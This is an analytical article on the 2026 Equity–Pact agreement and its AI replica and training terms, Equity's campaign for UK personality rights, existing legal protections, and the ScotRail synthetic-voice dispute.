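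The terms protect actors least when a producer first asks for consent. Carvel said that producers tell actors, "unless you do this, we won't give you the job." A right to refuse helps little if the actor expects to lose the part by using it, and the reported terms do not stop producers from making consent a condition of employment. The actor is in a better position by the time of the sequel, because the first job is over and the producer now wants something specific.

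If the studio gave the scan and the finished scenes to an AI developer to train a model that generates stunt sequences, and the model never reproduced the actor's face, no recognisable replica would appear in any project. The reported clauses on consent and payment would then probably not apply. The actor might still have a claim under data protection law, or over the copying of recordings, but would first have to find out what had happened.

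The replica could also remain on the studio's servers after the sequel. The access rule would reduce the risk of misuse, but only deleting the replica would eliminate that risk. A studio might sell its assets, or a hacker might copy the files and ignore the actor's right to refuse a future project.

### The red line and the recommendation to accept

Equity recommended that members accept the offer. This contradicts a literal reading of the open letter, whose signatories had ruled out any deal without key protections on AI training. The contradiction is harder to dismiss because training was the main unresolved AI issue when Equity held its ballot on scanning. Nearly all the voters said they were ready to act, but Equity reached a deal without holding a statutory ballot to test that support.

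Fleming defended the package as a whole. He told Creamer that it contained "the best AI provisions in the business" and ensured that the industry would value and prioritise human performance. He also pointed to gains outside AI:

- Minimum fees would rise by 24.1% over three years for films with budgets above £50 million, and by 9% for television.
- The period of television use covered by the agreement would fall from 15 years to 10, so that performers would receive secondary payments sooner.
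- Casting directors would have to give at least 72 hours' notice for a self-tape and ask for no more than six pages.
- New terms would deal with bullying and harassment, suitable hair and make-up for all ethnicities, and the casting of disabled artists in disabled roles.

The practical case for accepting is good. The existing agreements have no AI terms, so rejecting the offer would leave performers without contractual control over replicas while talks resumed. Winning more might require a statutory ballot and then industrial action, which would be costly for members with low and irregular incomes. The term is also three years, compared with SAG-AFTRA's four, so Equity could return to the issue of AI training sooner.

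The case against the deal is that three years is a long time given how quickly AI changes. If studios license their film libraries for training before the end of 2029, a later clause may do little for the performers in those films. Members were also unusually united in 2025 and drew unusual public attention, and Equity may find it hard to build the same pressure again. Neither Creamer nor EconoTimes quoted a member who opposed the deal, but the open letter had already set out the main objection.

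The offer on training is closer to Pact's position than to Equity's. Pact had wanted to leave the subject open for later discussion, and the offer roughly does that by including no explicit protection. Equity made more progress on replicas, where it had begun with no contractual terms. It has continued to press the government on training. The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) reported on 30 November that actors had signed an Equity-organised letter to the Culture Secretary accusing AI companies of "industrial-scale theft" of artistic works.

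The vote on the offer closed at noon that day, but news outlets had not reported a result by early December 2026. Members had to accept or reject the whole package, including the pay rises, so even a large majority in favour would not show that they were content with the AI terms. If they rejected it, Equity would have to resume negotiations with Pact, and it would still need a statutory ballot before members could lawfully refuse to be scanned.

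## The call for personality rights

An agreement with Pact gives an actor no claim against a stranger who makes a digital replica at home, or against a company in another industry. In 2026 Equity asked the government for a law that would apply to both, with personality rights covering appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement.

### What Equity proposed

The proposal has two parts, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Professional performers would have a property right that let them license their likeness for agreed uses and periods. Everyone would be able to object to unauthorised replicas and to false attribution, which means crediting someone with words or work they had no part in.

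Suppose a narrator licenses her voice to a publisher for one audiobook series over two years. If the publisher used the voice in a different series, or in the third year, she could enforce her property right. A nurse whose face appeared in a fake advertisement would have no such property right, but she could still object to the replica. The outline does not define who counts as a professional, which matters because most people in the industry also do other work.

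In 2022 Equity asked for a register of image rights like Guernsey's. The 2026 outline does not mention one. If Equity has dropped the register, performers would no longer need to apply for protection before a dispute began. The outline mentions licensing but not sale, and it does not mention protection after death, which the union also wanted in 2022.

The biggest change is that the new proposal explicitly covers politicians and the public. That gives Equity more potential allies, but one law would have to deal with lost wages, sexual abuse and election deepfakes. Denmark's government has tried a similar combination. The UK government's March 2026 *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* describes Danish plans for one replica right for performers and another for the general public.

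### From the party conference to the open letter

On 30 September 2026 the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised the Labour Party conference that she would "tackle abusive and non-consensual images". Georgia Harrison, a television personality, had also spoken to the conference about personal video of her being uploaded without permission. Fleming welcomed the pledge the same day and asked Nandy to add personality rights (Equity, 2026). He argued that performers were at high risk because recordings of their work were widely available, but that anyone could become a target.

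This linked the union's demand to a policy the minister already supported. The two did not match exactly, because Harrison's case involved real footage and Equity's proposal is about replicas. Fleming acknowledged the difference when he described AI-generated material as adding to the problem of real photos and videos.

Equity published a survey of its members on 22 October and opened a petition to Nandy in November. The petition page, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, recorded its tenth signature on 19 November and its 5,000th on the morning of 25 November. On the evening of 23 November, the total rose from 500 to 1,000 in less than 15 minutes, probably because Equity had just contacted its members.

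On 30 November, the last day of the Pact vote, the union publicised the text as an open letter from famous actors. Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen had signed it, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026). Brian Cox, Olivia Colman and Stephen Fry were also among the signatories.

News outlets gave very different totals. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) reported 5,000 Equity members. Inquisitr noted that The Guardian's figure was more than two dozen. Bryant (2026) reported more than 6,000 people in *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes*.

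The outlets were probably counting different things. Two dozen roughly fits the list of well-known names, and 5,000 matches the petition's total on 25 November. The 6,000 figure looks like a later total from the same petition, which Bryant linked to. It is safer to call the signatories "people" than "members", because the petition's wording includes supporters of the union and Equity invited the public to sign. If all 6,000 were members, they would make up about 12% of the union.

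A few days later, Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property expert, launched a separate petition for a publicity right, according to Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026). Equity's total does not include signatures on her petition.

### What the October survey can show

Equity (2026) reported that more than 2,100 members answered the October survey and that 91% of them supported personality rights to tackle AI exploitation. Among those whose voice or likeness had been digitally captured, just 13% were confident that the capture would appear only in places and ways they would be told about and happy with.

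Respondents had to meet two conditions to agree, so an actor who expected a studio to tell her about every use but disliked some of them could not have agreed. The other 87% may also include people who were unsure. Equity's announcement did not say how many respondents had been captured, so nobody outside the union can tell how many people the 13% represents.

In 2022, 93% of respondents wanted new legal protection against AI reproduction without consent. The later figure of 91% does not show that support has weakened, because the surveys asked different questions, and a person can want more protection without wanting this particular right. The later survey was also about working life in general and included designers, directors and stage managers, while the earlier one was about AI. Even if both had been random samples answering the same question, a two-point gap between groups of 430 and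 2,100 could easily arise by chance.

The earlier survey has no figure comparable to the 13%, because understanding a contract before signing it is different from trusting a company with a scan afterwards.

### Are there really "no protections in place"?

The open letter's signatories wrote that anyone can generate a lifelike replica and that "there are no protections in place". The second claim is wrong as a matter of law, and the table lists the main protections, most of which the UK government's report covers.

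| Law | How it can help | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate image offences | Creating or sharing a fake intimate image without consent is a crime | No help with a non-sexual replica |
| Data protection | People have rights over their personal data, including a right to erasure | Poor enforcement; uncertain rights over trained models |
| Performers' rights | A performer can control the copying of a recorded performance | A newly generated performance may contain no recording |
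| Passing off | A person with a commercial reputation can sue over a replica that misleads consumers | Little use to unknown performers; untested against replicas when the government reported |

The claim is least accurate about one of the letter's examples, "abusive sexualised videos of women". Parliament has already made many of these illegal, although that does not guarantee that the police will find the person responsible or that every copy will be removed.

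Equity made a better argument on the petition page, just below the letter, where it complained that enforcement of copyright law and GDPR was "completely lacking". This implies that some relevant law already exists. Equity also told the government that the courts were not properly enforcing performers' data protection rights.

Copyright and trade marks add little protection. The producer usually owns the copyright in a film or sound recording, and that copyright does not cover a singer's voice itself. A performer could register a clip of their voice as a trade mark if it was distinctive enough, but the protection would depend on the words in the clip, so a replica speaking different words might not infringe.

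John Enser, a copyright specialist at the law firm CMS, described the problem more accurately than the signatories did. He said performers have "no direct protections" against replicas, Inquisitr reported. He thinks someone who uses an actor's voice to make a deepfake has probably infringed somebody's rights, but those rights may belong to a film studio.

### The synthetic voice on Scotland's trains

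A dispute in Scotland shows how these laws can fail to protect a performer. In early 2025 the train operator ScotRail introduced an AI announcer developed by the speech company ReadSpeaker. Pavis and Lees wrote in *AI human avatars* that the voice was a replica of the actor Gayanne Potter's. They said the companies had used it without her knowledge or consent and that ScotRail faced possible litigation.

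Potter's most promising claim is probably under data protection law, because a replica of her voice must be built from data about her. But the dispute could involve several assets. Pavis and Lees explain that a developer collects recordings, may turn them into biometric templates, and uses the data to fine-tune a model that can produce unlimited speech. Developers often claim copyright or trade secrets in the model, while the person whose voice it reproduces has privacy rights in the data. Pavis and Lees consider the law unclear on how to balance these claims and rights. If Potter had signed a contract for the original recordings, ReadSpeaker could also argue that she had agreed to this use.

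Performers' rights under the 1988 Act cover readings of literary works, so copying a recorded reading to train the system could infringe Potter's rights if she had neither consented to the copying nor transferred those rights. The announcements are harder to challenge because, if the software generates the name of a station that Potter never recorded, the result may not contain a copy of her performance.

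A passing off claim by Potter looks weak, because she would need to show that she had a commercial reputation and that the announcements misled people in a way that damaged her. Passengers heard an unnamed voice, and few would have taken it as an endorsement by a particular actor. Stephen Fry would have a stronger case over the documentary that, according to the government, used an AI copy of his voice without permission. Viewers know his voice and might well assume that he had agreed to narrate it. The law on intimate images does not apply to either case.

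Under Equity's proposal, Potter could base her claim on her voice, without having to find a copied recording or prove that passengers recognised her. ScotRail would need to show that she had given permission. A contract licensing a synthetic voice for a narrow purpose would not cover train announcements, but the new right might not help her if she had signed away every use forever.

### The government's position

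The government now agrees with much of Equity's account of the problem. It wrote in March that existing protections do not give most people "meaningful control of their image or voice" or access to realistic remedies. But it has not accepted the union's solution, and promised only to consider whether a personality right "may be appropriate", as one of several options. It said it also wanted to promote growth and innovation.

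Parliament has put some pressure on ministers to go further. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended new statutory protection against unauthorised replicas in March, according to Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026). Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, planned to introduce a bill on 9 September that would ban "digital twins" made without explicit consent. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, she defined these broadly enough to include the profiles that technology companies build to predict people's behaviour. She suggested exempting deceased people from the consent requirement, which differed from Equity's 2022 position on dead performers.

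In the March report, ministers also stopped favouring a copyright exception for AI training with an opt-out, a proposal Budd had opposed. Osborne Clarke (2026) pointed out that they had not ruled out any option, although some coverage described the plan as withdrawn. The change would not help Potter or Fry much, because stronger copyright mainly helps whoever owns the recordings.

Progress on replicas has been slow. In a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament in March, the government promised a summer consultation on how to address the harms "while protecting legitimate innovation". The consultation had not opened by 13 October, when Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, asked the creative industries minister for a launch date. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which minister was responsible for the subject after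 a departmental reorganisation. On 30 November Nandy's department was still saying the consultation would begin before the end of the year.

### Parody, soundalikes and studio contracts

Film and technology companies generally told the government that existing law was sufficient if properly enforced. The Motion Picture Association, which represents American studios, warned that even a narrow law on replicas could discourage storytelling and parody. The AI company Anthropic asked for rules that would not impede "new creativity and expression".

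Equity's wording leaves unclear whether a replica would have to be malicious to be unlawful. In the letter, the signatories asked for rights to stop "malicious" replicas, but the outline of the proposal covers any unauthorised replica. A comedian who makes an AI version of a minister to mock government policy has no permission and usually no malice. If the law required malice, most parody would be safe, but Potter would probably lose, since nothing suggests that ScotRail wanted to harm her. If the law required only a lack of consent, Potter would have a good claim, but the comedian would need an exception, as would a news programme that showed a fake video to expose it.

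A law based on consent, with exceptions for parody and news, therefore fits Equity's aims better than one based on malice. The letter proposed no exceptions. Pavis's earlier reforms to performers' rights, which Equity had endorsed, would have kept the existing exceptions, but a right belonging to the whole public would affect many more kinds of speech.

Soundalikes are a harder problem. In 2024, after Scarlett Johansson had refused to voice its chatbot, OpenAI released a voice that closely resembled hers. Wolters Kluwer's *Performers’ rights in the age of generative AI* says that the company had used another, unknown actor. A broad right over voices might have helped Johansson, but it could also have prevented the other woman from getting work because of how she naturally sounds. Extending the right to mannerisms and movement would make such conflicts more likely. One solution would be to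 ask whether a company set out to imitate a particular person, although that would be difficult to prove without its internal messages.

Performers could also end up signing the new right over to studios, as Pavis warned MPs in 2024. UK law already lets them transfer their economic rights permanently. Equity's plan to license likenesses for agreed uses and periods suggests narrower deals, but a studio could still ask for a complete transfer in its standard contract unless the law prevented it.

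In the government's consultation, some performers wanted control that nobody could take from them, while the organisations that represent performers commercially often wanted a right that performers could assign. Assignment has a practical advantage because a large company can pursue infringers more easily than an individual can. Warner Music and Sony Music told the government that people had uploaded several thousand unauthorised voice clones of their artists to streaming services, and that takedown notices had worked only some of the time. If performers could not sell the right but could authorise a label or union to enforce it, they would keep most of that advantage.

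Pavis and Lees recommended both personal and property rights, and a ban on contracts that take a person's likeness without free and informed consent or fair compensation. Companies can work on such terms, as H&M did when it made digital copies of 30 models and let them keep ownership of their replicas.

Pact, which was negotiating with Equity at the time of the consultation, also cautioned against legislation and preferred stronger transparency rules on AI training. The British Copyright Council, whose members come from across the creative industries, wanted ministers to study how any new law would affect established bargaining between unions and producers. This concern is reasonable because a producer might need one permission under the law and another under the collective agreement. Parliament could avoid this by accepting consent given under the agreement, if that consent covered the specific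 use.

The cost of enforcing the right may matter as much to Equity's members as its wording. In the October survey, 48% of respondents said they earned less than £10,000 a year on average from performance-related work, so few could afford a long court case against a technology company. Pavis and Lees suggested letting people bring claims through the small claims track of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court.
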